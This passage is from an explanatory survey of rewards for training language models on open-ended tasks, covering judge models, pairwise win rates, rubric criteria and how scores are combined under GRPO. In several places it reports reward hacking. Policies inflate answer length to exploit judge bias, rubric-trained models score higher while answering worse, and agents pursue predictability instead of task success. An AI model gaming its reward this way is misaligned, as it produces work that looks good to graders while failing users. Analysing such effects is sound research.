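Across ten sets of comparisons, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, a similar system without reinforcement learning. Training the generator before the judge in each cycle lowered the average to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues argue that a weak judge gives the generator noisy feedback. But about 70% of the drop comes from one test of precise instruction-following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%, so the order may matter less on the other tests. On a set of writing comparisons, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%, the best of the systems tested but not far above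 the 50% expected from guessing.

Xu and colleagues trained a policy by having the judge compare each sampled response with the one the same policy produced when it always chose the most probable token. The judge compared each pair in both orders, so the reward was 0, ½ or 1. A 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on three benchmarks rose from 46.8% to 55.4%, compared with 52.3% when RM-R1 supplied the reward. Well over half of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers. The raw AlpacaEval score rose by 22.7 points, but the length-corrected score rose by 8.6, which suggests that longer answers produced much of the improvement.

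### A cheap scorer that compares with a reference

Reasoning before every verdict takes a lot of compute when training needs millions of grades. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a much smaller grader with 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and a response and predicts a quality rating. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 examples rated from 1 to 5, rescaling each rating $s$ to $(s-1)/4$ and minimising the squared error. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, PrefBERT's output has a fixed range, from 0 for the worst rating to 1 for the best.

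Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy using GRPO with PrefBERT as the reward model, and another with a Bradley-Terry reward model 20 times the size of PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated the two policies almost equally, at 3.98 out of 5 with PrefBERT and 3.99 with the larger reward model. People rated them 3.36 and 2.55, respectively, and rated the untrained policy 3.21. The policy trained with the larger reward model wrote an average of 710 words per answer, compared with 258 for the other, and had reached the length limit by step 60. Liang and colleagues give an example of the scoring error behind these long answers. For a prompt that asked for 66 words, the larger reward model gave 0.37 to a 688-word response and 0.22 to a 58-word one, while PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82.

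There are two reasons to be cautious about the human ratings. The four raters had also written the paper, although they didn't know which model had produced each answer, and PrefBERT's averages on the three datasets are all 3.5 or higher, which is inconsistent with its overall average of 3.36. The experiment also can't show that ratings make better training data than comparisons, because only PrefBERT saw a reference answer, and a reference of normal length discourages 700-word replies. But it does show that GPT-4's ratings didn't reflect a fault that human readers noticed at once.

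### Comparing responses within a group

Absolute scores often fail to separate the responses in a group. *ArenaRL* (2026) calls this "discriminative collapse". If a judge gives 8 out of 10 to every response, every GRPO advantage is zero. The alternative is to compare each response with the other $G-1$ in its group and use its win rate as the reward:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}y_{i\succ j}$$

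Here $y_{i\succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and 0 otherwise. If four responses have a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Comparing all pairs takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgments, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Group size | Scoring each response | All pairs | All pairs, both orders |
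|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

Judging each rubric criterion separately multiplies the number of judgments again. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, suggest Swiss-system tournaments, which need on the order of $G\log G$ comparisons. In a group of 64, that would be far fewer than comparing every pair, but in a group of eight it would save little. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead divides the group into random pairs and judges each pair in both orders. Eight responses then take eight judgments, the same number as scoring each response separately. With so few comparisons, however, the reward depends on the choice of partner (*Think Before You Score*, 2026), so one of the two best responses loses if they are paired with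 each other.

Win rates only require a judge to pick the better of two responses, so it doesn't have to score them on a consistent scale. The standard also rises as the policy improves, because each response is compared with others from the current policy. Once every response gets the maximum absolute score, those scores no longer provide a signal, but a judge comparing two responses still has to pick a winner.

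Because win rates compare responses only within a group, they can keep reinforcing a judge's bias. If the judge favours longer answers, the longest response in each group wins, however long the answers have already become. Win rates also don't measure how much better one response is than another. Four nearly identical responses get the same advantages as four very different ones if the judge puts them in a consistent order, so the policy may learn from trivial differences.

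Judges can be inconsistent. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three responses have a win rate of ½ and provide no training signal. Some judges favour whichever response comes first. Showing each pair in both orders turns this preference into a tie, but doubles the number of judge calls.

When responses in a group are compared with each other, their average win rate is always ½, even if every response is bad, and the best of a bad group still gets a positive advantage. GRPO also discards the average when it uses absolute scores, but developers can still see that average in the training log. With win rates, the logged reward stays flat whether the policy improves or deteriorates, so developers need an outside test to find out which is happening.

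### Do comparisons train better policies?

Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with absolute scores and with win rates, using the same rubric for both. They tried each reward with a fixed rubric and with a curriculum that introduces the rubric's criteria one at a time.

| Measure | Rubric | Absolute scores | Win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, wins against the untrained model | Fixed | 57.5% | 69.6% |
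| | Curriculum | 55.7% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing v3, wins against the untrained model | Fixed | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| | Curriculum | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing v3, score out of 100 | Fixed | 48.5 | 47.6 |
| | Curriculum | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| HealthBench, improvement | Curriculum | 13.4% | 14.6% |

For fiction, training on win rates gave clearly better results when the test compared stories, but made almost no difference when a judge scored each story alone. Comparisons may be more sensitive, or the policy may have learned features that win comparisons without making a story much better. A FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On HealthBench the difference was small. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the criteria, which often concern facts, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects. A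 judge can score such criteria consistently without comparing responses, so comparisons add less.

In an image-generation experiment, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) changed the form of the reward but kept the same reward model, converting its scores into win rates within each group. Training on the raw scores had made the generator drift towards dark pictures. Using win rates greatly reduced this drift, probably because ranks limit the effect of extreme scores. For example, if four responses score 9.0, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, GRPO gives the top response an advantage of 1.73 with raw scores and 1.34 with win rates.

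### Is judging easier than producing?

The judge in Motwani and colleagues' experiments was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. Training with such a judge can work only if a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. They call this the generation-verification gap and define it as

$$\bar V^{(N)}-\bar G$$

where $\bar G$ is the average quality of a single response and $\bar V^{(N)}$ is the average quality of the response that the model picks from $N$ of its own. To test for a gap, they had models write several stories, compare every pair and choose the one with the most wins. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then assessed the choices. The chosen stories beat single samples more than half the time from $N=2$ onwards. The margin grew with $N$, and it was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

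For two responses, Motwani and colleagues show that the gap equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better response. If the responses differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70% of the time, choosing between them gains 0.04 on average. The gain disappears if all the responses become equally good or bad, or if the judge can no longer tell them apart.

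The gap can also be negative even when the judge is usually right. Suppose nine pairs out of ten differ in quality by 0.05 and the judge is right on 80% of them, while the tenth differs by 0.9 and the judge is right only 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 73%, but its choices lower average quality by about 0.02 compared with choosing at random. This could happen in medicine if a judge reliably picks the clearer of two safe answers but tends to pick a confident, dangerous answer over a safe one.

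Judging an answer is probably easier than writing one when the faults are visible in the text, as with a confusing plot. It is less likely to be easier when the judge and the writer lack the same knowledge. A model that wrongly treats ibuprofen as harmless with lisinopril will probably choose the most reassuring of its own answers, and drawing more samples only adds to the reassuring answers it can choose from. Likewise, picking the better of two research plans may require knowing how the experiments would turn out.

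Because GPT-5.2 assesses the choices, the test could find a gap where human readers would see no improvement if both models are biased toward the same superficial features. A positive result before training also doesn't guarantee that training will keep helping. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small update improves quality in proportion to the current policy's gap, which can shrink or turn negative as the responses change. A developer would therefore need to repeat the test during training, preferably with human readers.

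## How do rubrics become rewards, and how much do they improve training?

A model that doesn't know ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of a patient on lisinopril is a poor judge of answers about the two drugs, but it can easily tell whether an answer mentions kidney damage. So someone who knows the subject, or a model given a good answer, writes a rubric listing what a response should contain, and the judge only has to check for those items.

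### From criteria to an update

First, a person or a model writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. The policy then samples a group of responses, and a grader decides which criteria each response meets. A formula turns the verdicts into one number per response, which GRPO treats like any other reward. Gunjal and colleagues call the usual formula *explicit aggregation*:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

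Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. For the 90-word ibuprofen answer that names only the kidney risk, the formula gives (5 + 1)/10, or 0.6. Dividing by the total weight stops prompts with long rubrics from producing larger rewards. The division matters in Dr. GRPO but not in GRPO, which already rescales the rewards in each group.

The table puts this answer (A) in a group with three others.

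| Answer | Kidneys (5) | Blood pressure (3) | Pharmacist or doctor (1) | Under 150 words (1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.6 | +0.47 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| D | No | No | No | Yes | 0.1 | −1.09 |

An all-or-nothing reward would fail all four answers, but with the rubric the policy learns to prefer those that mention the kidney risk. However, the update doesn't use the individual verdicts, so every token in answer B gets the same advantage of +1.41, including the ones that made it too long.

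In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the response together with the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. Scoring 16 responses this way takes 16 judgments, while judging each of seven or eight criteria separately would take about 120. The judge can also catch problems that adding up separate scores would miss, such as an answer that names the kidney risk and then tells the patient to ignore it. But the developer can't see which criterion lowered the score, and the judge determines how much each one counts. When criteria are scored separately, a weighted sum is only the simplest of several formulas for combining the scores.

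### The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both from reference answers. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO ran for 300 steps. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on GPT-4o-mini's plain ratings from 1 to 10, made with or without a reference answer.

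Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, ahead of explicit aggregation with weights set by hand. Compared with plain ratings, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the grading criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a 7% improvement would raise a score of 35% to about 37%. Implicit aggregation had only a small lead over ratings that used a reference answer.

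A second experiment gives a better idea of where the gain comes from. The researchers trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. All three rubric methods in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
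| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference | 35.9% |

Compared with plain ratings, giving the judge a reference answer raised the result by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without a reference raised it by 8.1. A rubric written from a reference raised it by 12.0, less than the two gains combined, so references and rubrics seem to help in partly the same way, by indicating what the judge should look for. Turning the reference into a list of criteria added 4.2 points more than showing the judge the reference itself.

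Gunjal and colleagues also say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed ratings with a reference, but it led by only 0.3 points. Elsewhere they report 37.2% for what appears to be nearly the same setup that scored 35.9%. Differences of about a point, including the model-written rubrics' lead over the human-written ones, may therefore be due to chance.

In a further comparison of six writers of rubrics without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and those by the much smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct still led to 31.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have medical knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacks, so the gain over plain ratings probably comes from making the judge check specific points instead of forming a general impression.

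The HealthBench gain may not reflect better advice, however, because HealthBench is itself graded with rubrics and a policy that has learned to mention many specific points may score well on it. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini also graded both the training responses and the HealthBench answers, so the policy could have gained by learning that judge's preferences. The GPQA-Diamond result has neither problem, but the gain there was much smaller. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, also found gains on tests that don't use rubrics. They derived rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a judge that saw supporting material hidden from the policy. The model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

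Gunjal and colleagues argue that rubrics are especially useful with small judges. When they trained policies with different judges, the rubric raised the result by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, so the gains did not fall steadily as judges got larger. Their claim is better supported by another test, in which judges compared about 3,000 physician-approved answers with deliberately worsened versions. Rubrics improved the accuracy of every judge, with the largest gains for the smallest. A rubric written from the approved answer has an advantage in this test, but rubrics written without it also beat plain ratings.

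### Writing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues asked the rubric writer for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each clear enough for a reader with no outside knowledge to check. The writer also had to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

One of their science examples is a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. Only one of the seven criteria the model wrote repeats this answer, and the others come from the question and the model's own knowledge. One of these rewards explaining how immulcifiers change solubility. The word is probably a garbled version of "emulsifiers", and a response that pointed this out could lose credit.

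Pitfall criteria are easy to word badly. In explicit aggregation, a response gains credit for meeting a criterion, so a pitfall criterion has to describe avoiding the mistake, as it does in the boric acid rubric. But a rubric for a question about treating acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, has the pitfall "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that took this literally would give credit for leaving out the warning. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models struggle to anticipate common mistakes, but confusing wording could also be part of the reason. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, so there is little sign that the labels helped.

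The researchers also tried judging every response on whether it was correct, complete, concise and useful, but these general criteria worked less well than criteria written for each prompt. To decide whether a response "contains correct information", the judge needs to have the correct answer already, whereas a criterion written for the prompt can include it.

A fixed rubric can still be specific if the task is narrow. *IterSynth* (2026) trains research agents to search for information. To build the rubrics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, and listed what separated them. It produced 20 lists of criteria for planning and 20 for combining the findings, then merged each set of 20 into a single rubric of no more than five criteria. Both rubrics stayed the same throughout training.

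*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual prompts. Four small models answered each instruction, and a 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways a response could fail. A model trained with these checklists scored 75.3% on FollowBench, which tests following several constraints at once, compared with 72.8% for one trained with checklists written from the instruction alone. The two scored nearly the same on InFoBench, another test of following instructions. Checklists written from the instruction alone tend to just repeat it, while weak responses show which requirements a model is likely to miss.

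Models that write rubrics can also learn from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that, for research reports, a rubric generator trained by reinforcement learning led to better results than general criteria written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

The evidence on whether experts write better rubrics than models is mixed. *Writer-R1* (2026) compared rubrics for creative and practical writing across three DeepSeek models. Rubrics by Kimi-K2 scored slightly higher than human-curated ones for all three (0.809 against 0.803 in one case), but those by DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for only one. *RUBAS* (2026), which studies the safety of AI agents, compared model-written rubrics with human-revised versions on 200 training examples. Overall scoring patterns were similar, but the revised rubrics were generally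 stricter, mainly because people had tightened vague or lenient criteria. Strictness matters more for safety than for style, because a lenient criterion can reward a dangerous action.

### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also compares rubrics with other graders. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each of many real user instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model scored both responses on every checklist item, and a program helped score items that could be tested exactly. The policy then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in a stored pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't sample new responses as the policy changes.

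| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The IFEval figures are the share of prompts whose response met every constraint under strict marking, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

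The last two rows are the most informative because both use the same judge. Adding a checklist improved all five scores by 3.6 to 8.0 points, perhaps because it helps the judge tell good responses from bad ones. In one example, the judge scored two translations of "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, one correct and the other a garbled mixture of languages. It gave both 100 points without a checklist, but gave the correct one 95 and the garbled one 0 with a checklist.

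The comparison with the reward model only partly supports the paper's title. Checklists did better on the first three tests, which contain instructions with explicit requirements. Training with Skywork gave higher scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use more general requests. Checklists therefore seem better for teaching a policy to do everything a prompt asks, but not necessarily for making it more helpful in general.

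Skywork was also much better than checklist scores at predicting which response people preferred. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons, Skywork was right 98.1% of the time and checklist scores 88.5%. Part of the gap is probably due to weaker checklists, since the ones for this test came from the prompts alone. Still, the results show that the grader that is more accurate on a standard test isn't necessarily the better one for training.

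Grading took about four days on eight H100 GPUs because the judge gave each item 25 scores and averaged them. Using three scores reduced this to 32 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

*Autorubric* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and about seven expert-written criteria for each prompt. The model's average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. Average length fell by a third, so longer answers can't explain the gain. However, the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to report, so the improvement is probably overstated.

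### Rubrics for style and creative writing

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, applied rubrics to qualities such as empathy and literary style. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both together, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on just over 5,000 examples. Many of these rubrics rate each quality on a scale instead of using yes-or-no criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such scales as a compromise between yes-or-no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are detailed but hard to turn into a number.

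The trained model, Rubicon, averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, up from 65.3 before training. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 68.1. More than a third of Rubicon's gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. Scores on the two writing benchmarks rose by 4.1 and 4.5 points.

Scores on some other tests fell, from 83.6 to 81.7 on IFEval, from 63.0 to 60.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 63.8 to 59.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later tested Rubicon independently and also found better results on open-ended requests but worse ones on IFEval and another instruction-following test.

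Huang and colleagues call this trade-off the "seesaw effect". Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, and training only on instruction-following lowered the emotional intelligence score by 2.2. They therefore trained the final model on instructions first and then on creative tasks. They didn't train a comparison model with a plain judge or a reward model, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the rubrics and how much from extra practice on this kind of task.

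The researchers' own example also raises doubts about whether the style rubrics worked as intended. One rubric specifies a "plain narrative" with short, simple sentences and understated emotion. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model invented a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and described its body as "a symphony of ache". The untrained model replied that it had no personal experiences and asked about the user's. The researchers present the trained model's answer as more human and expressive, and some readers may agree, but it is hardly plain.

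### When the policy grades itself

Checking every response against many criteria is slow. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025), prompts had an average of 11 criteria and the policy wrote four responses to each prompt, so the judge made about 44 decisions per prompt. With a separate judge, grading took more than half of each training step's time.

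They solved this by having the current policy grade its own answers. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of HealthBench's easier prompts, using the physicians' criteria, and tested it on the 1,000 hardest, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Model | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 14.7% |
| Trained with a fixed copy of itself as judge | 44.6% |
| Trained with the current policy as judge | 48.6% to 50.0% |
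| OpenAI o3 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 46.2% |

Self-grading also cut the time per training step by 35% early on and 25% later, with half as many graphics processors. A policy that grades itself could raise its rewards by becoming more lenient, but leniency alone can't explain the higher score, because an outside model graded the final test. The policy's agreement with physicians' verdicts also didn't fall during training.

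Most of the improvement came from training on the rubrics, since even training with the fixed judge raised the score by 30 points. The policy judged its own answers, but physicians had supplied the medical knowledge in the criteria. The gains were smaller when Ye and colleagues used synthetic training data instead. The comparison with GPT-5 is also weak evidence about general medical ability, because the trained model had been trained on thousands of prompts from the same benchmark, with the same kind of criteria.

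The answers became longer and more complete, but also less concise, clear and readable. A rubric with many criteria for content and few for clarity encourages this, because every extra fact might earn points and the added length loses few.

In two studies, expert knowledge was more useful for grading the policy's own answers than as text for it to copy. Ye and colleagues first trained the policy to copy HealthBench's ideal answers, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 19.9% to almost zero, with another model as grader and the policy's step-by-step reasoning turned off. Imitation also came last in the HealthBench comparison by Gunjal and colleagues.

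### What developers disclose

Developers of large models have described, in varying detail, using judges for open-ended tasks. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged answers to open-ended questions itself, with several votes per judgment. Taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%.

Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, compares pairs of responses against a small set of rubrics, according to Ye and colleagues. They instead chose many criteria specific to each prompt, partly because they expected these to be harder to exploit.

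Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, produced both Rubicon and the self-grading experiments, and it released Rubicon's trained model publicly. Researchers at Apple did the work on checklists. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, produced *Rubrics as Rewards*. These papers show that companies are investing in the method, but not that their commercial models depend on it.

Benchmark results for finished models don't show how much any one reward helped. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, reports that its model won 66% of 527 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing reports in Chinese, but the base model, the training data and every stage of training could have contributed to that result. Measuring a rubric's effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the rubric.

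## How should scores on several criteria be combined into one training signal?

A weighted sum lets a response make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. In the ibuprofen rubric, the kidney warning carries 5 of the 10 points, so a long answer that names only the kidney risk scores 0.5. An answer that never mentions the kidneys but meets the other three criteria also scores 0.5. The two answers get the same advantage, although the second could endanger a patient with weak kidneys.

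Raising the weight of the kidney warning from 5 to 6 would put the first answer ahead. But an answer without the warning would still raise its score by adding other items. If no response in a group mentions the kidneys, the policy can learn only those other items from that group.

### Testing the combination rule on its own

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the criteria fixed and changed how they were combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO and used a language model to give its answers two scores. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each case, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

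| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

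ProRubric, the paper's own method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, one for each phase of a consultation. A response earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a mistake named in the group's description.

The weighted sum harmed appropriateness the most, and changing the weights didn't help. A test on 300 clinical cases suggests why. Adding an item to an answer without explaining it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

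Under the better rules, no criterion earns points entirely on its own. Strictness doesn't explain the improvement, because ProRubric did about as well with partial credit, and so did a single overall score. However, the better rules recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric's answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's. Imitating the example answers supplied with the same prompts was a better remedy here than a better combination rule. It gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric, although it lowered the score on graduate-level science questions.

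### Required criteria and all-or-nothing rewards

The most direct way to prevent compensation is to make some criteria compulsory. The table compares three rules on the ibuprofen question.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, kidney warning required | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney risk only, over 150 words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everything except the kidney risk | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except the pharmacist or doctor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
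| All four criteria | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Requiring only the kidney warning separates the first two answers and still gives credit for improvements to the rest. An all-or-nothing reward treats the first three answers as equally bad, which brings back the problem of all-wrong groups. In the earlier example, where the policy meets each of the four criteria half the time and one response in 16 passes, about 60% of groups of eight contain no passing response. With the weighted sum, eight responses would almost never get identical rewards. ProRubric reports a similar effect when all the criteria were put in one group, with identical rewards in about two-thirds of the sampled groups of responses and lower coverage.

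Strict rules also make it less rewarding to improve one criterion at a time. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with independent probability $p_i$, and the criterion belongs to a group $k$ that must hold together, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j,$$

where $W_k$ is the group's weight and $W$ the total weight. In the four-criterion example, raising the chance of a kidney warning from 50% to 60% raises the pass rate only from 6.25% to 7.5%. The last missing criterion, by contrast, is worth the full reward.

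A strict rule also compounds the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on each of eight criteria, with independent errors. It would pass a perfect response only 66% of the time and a response with one fault only 3.5% of the time. Strictness therefore produces many false negatives and few false positives, and false negatives were less harmful in the earlier code experiments.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reward rules directly by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a specially trained judge checking each criterion. The scores below are the percentage of test responses that met every criterion.

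| Training reward | Single request | Long conversation | System instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half all-or-nothing, half fraction met | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the other two rows seem to contain errors. The mixed reward's reported average, 55.7, repeats the number in the first column, while its three scores average 52.8. Depending on which number is wrong, the mixed reward may have done better or worse than the fraction. In the last row, the first two scores may be swapped, because every other model in the paper does better on single requests than on long conversations.

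Two features of the experiment favoured the strict rule. The test was all-or-nothing, so the policy trained with the strict rule was trained on exactly what the test measured. The untrained model met every criterion in about half of its test responses. At that success rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain no passing response, so the strict reward lost little information. The result gives no reason to expect the strict rule to do as well on a task where one response in 16 passes.

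Several methods fall between these extremes. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) divides a rubric into required criteria with partial credit, bonus criteria that can only add to the reward, and penalty criteria that can only reduce it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses criteria that depend on one another. For example, an answer shouldn't get credit for explaining which patients are most at risk if it has named the wrong risk. This method needs a map of the dependencies, which takes extra work to produce.

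Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained models to answer questions about images with a method called RLR³, which gives a response zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. On three training datasets, RLR³ averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% for ordinary answer checking. RLR³ also used more detailed criteria and a different scoring system, so the essential criteria may not explain the gain.

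### When the scores in a group are close together

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in rubric scores, just as it does with probability rewards. For example, a group of four responses with rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.71 gets advantages of −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0. A group with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 gets the same advantages, although the gap between its best and worst rewards is 30 times as large. Without the division, the best response's advantage would be 0.01 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

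The division can also cancel a criterion's weight. Suppose all four answers to the ibuprofen question miss every criterion except that one stays under 150 words. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short answer gets an advantage of +1.73. It would get exactly the same advantage if it were the only answer to name the kidney risk, with a reward of 0.5. In general, if the rewards in a group are $R_i=C+\lambda s_i$, where $C$ is the same for every response and $\lambda$ is the weight of the only criterion that differs, then

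$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ has dropped out, so making it smaller doesn't make the criterion matter less in that group.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem. Language-model agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and received 10 points for success. They also earned a small reward at each step when their predictions of what they would observe next improved. In groups where every attempt failed, the attempts differed mainly in that small reward, and the division scaled those differences up to full strength. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of completing the tasks. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward, the final success rate never exceeded 1%. Removing only the division restored the success rate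 to that of agents trained without the prediction reward.

The risk is mostly limited to rewards that can take many values. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the division changes the relative weight of mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51. But if the reward is the share of 40 people who chose a recommended item, one person's choice can count as much as the same choice by all 40. One training run with such a reward broke down after about 850 steps, while another, which used a different model and length controls, did not.

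Other experiments also suggest that the effect depends on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with finely graded, noisy rewards and made little difference on mathematics problems graded right or wrong. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, with rewards designed to be highest on average for honest probabilities. With the division, the model became overconfident and its probability forecasts got worse, but an accuracy test alone would have missed this because the model still picked the right outcome about as often.

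### When judge noise reverses an advantage

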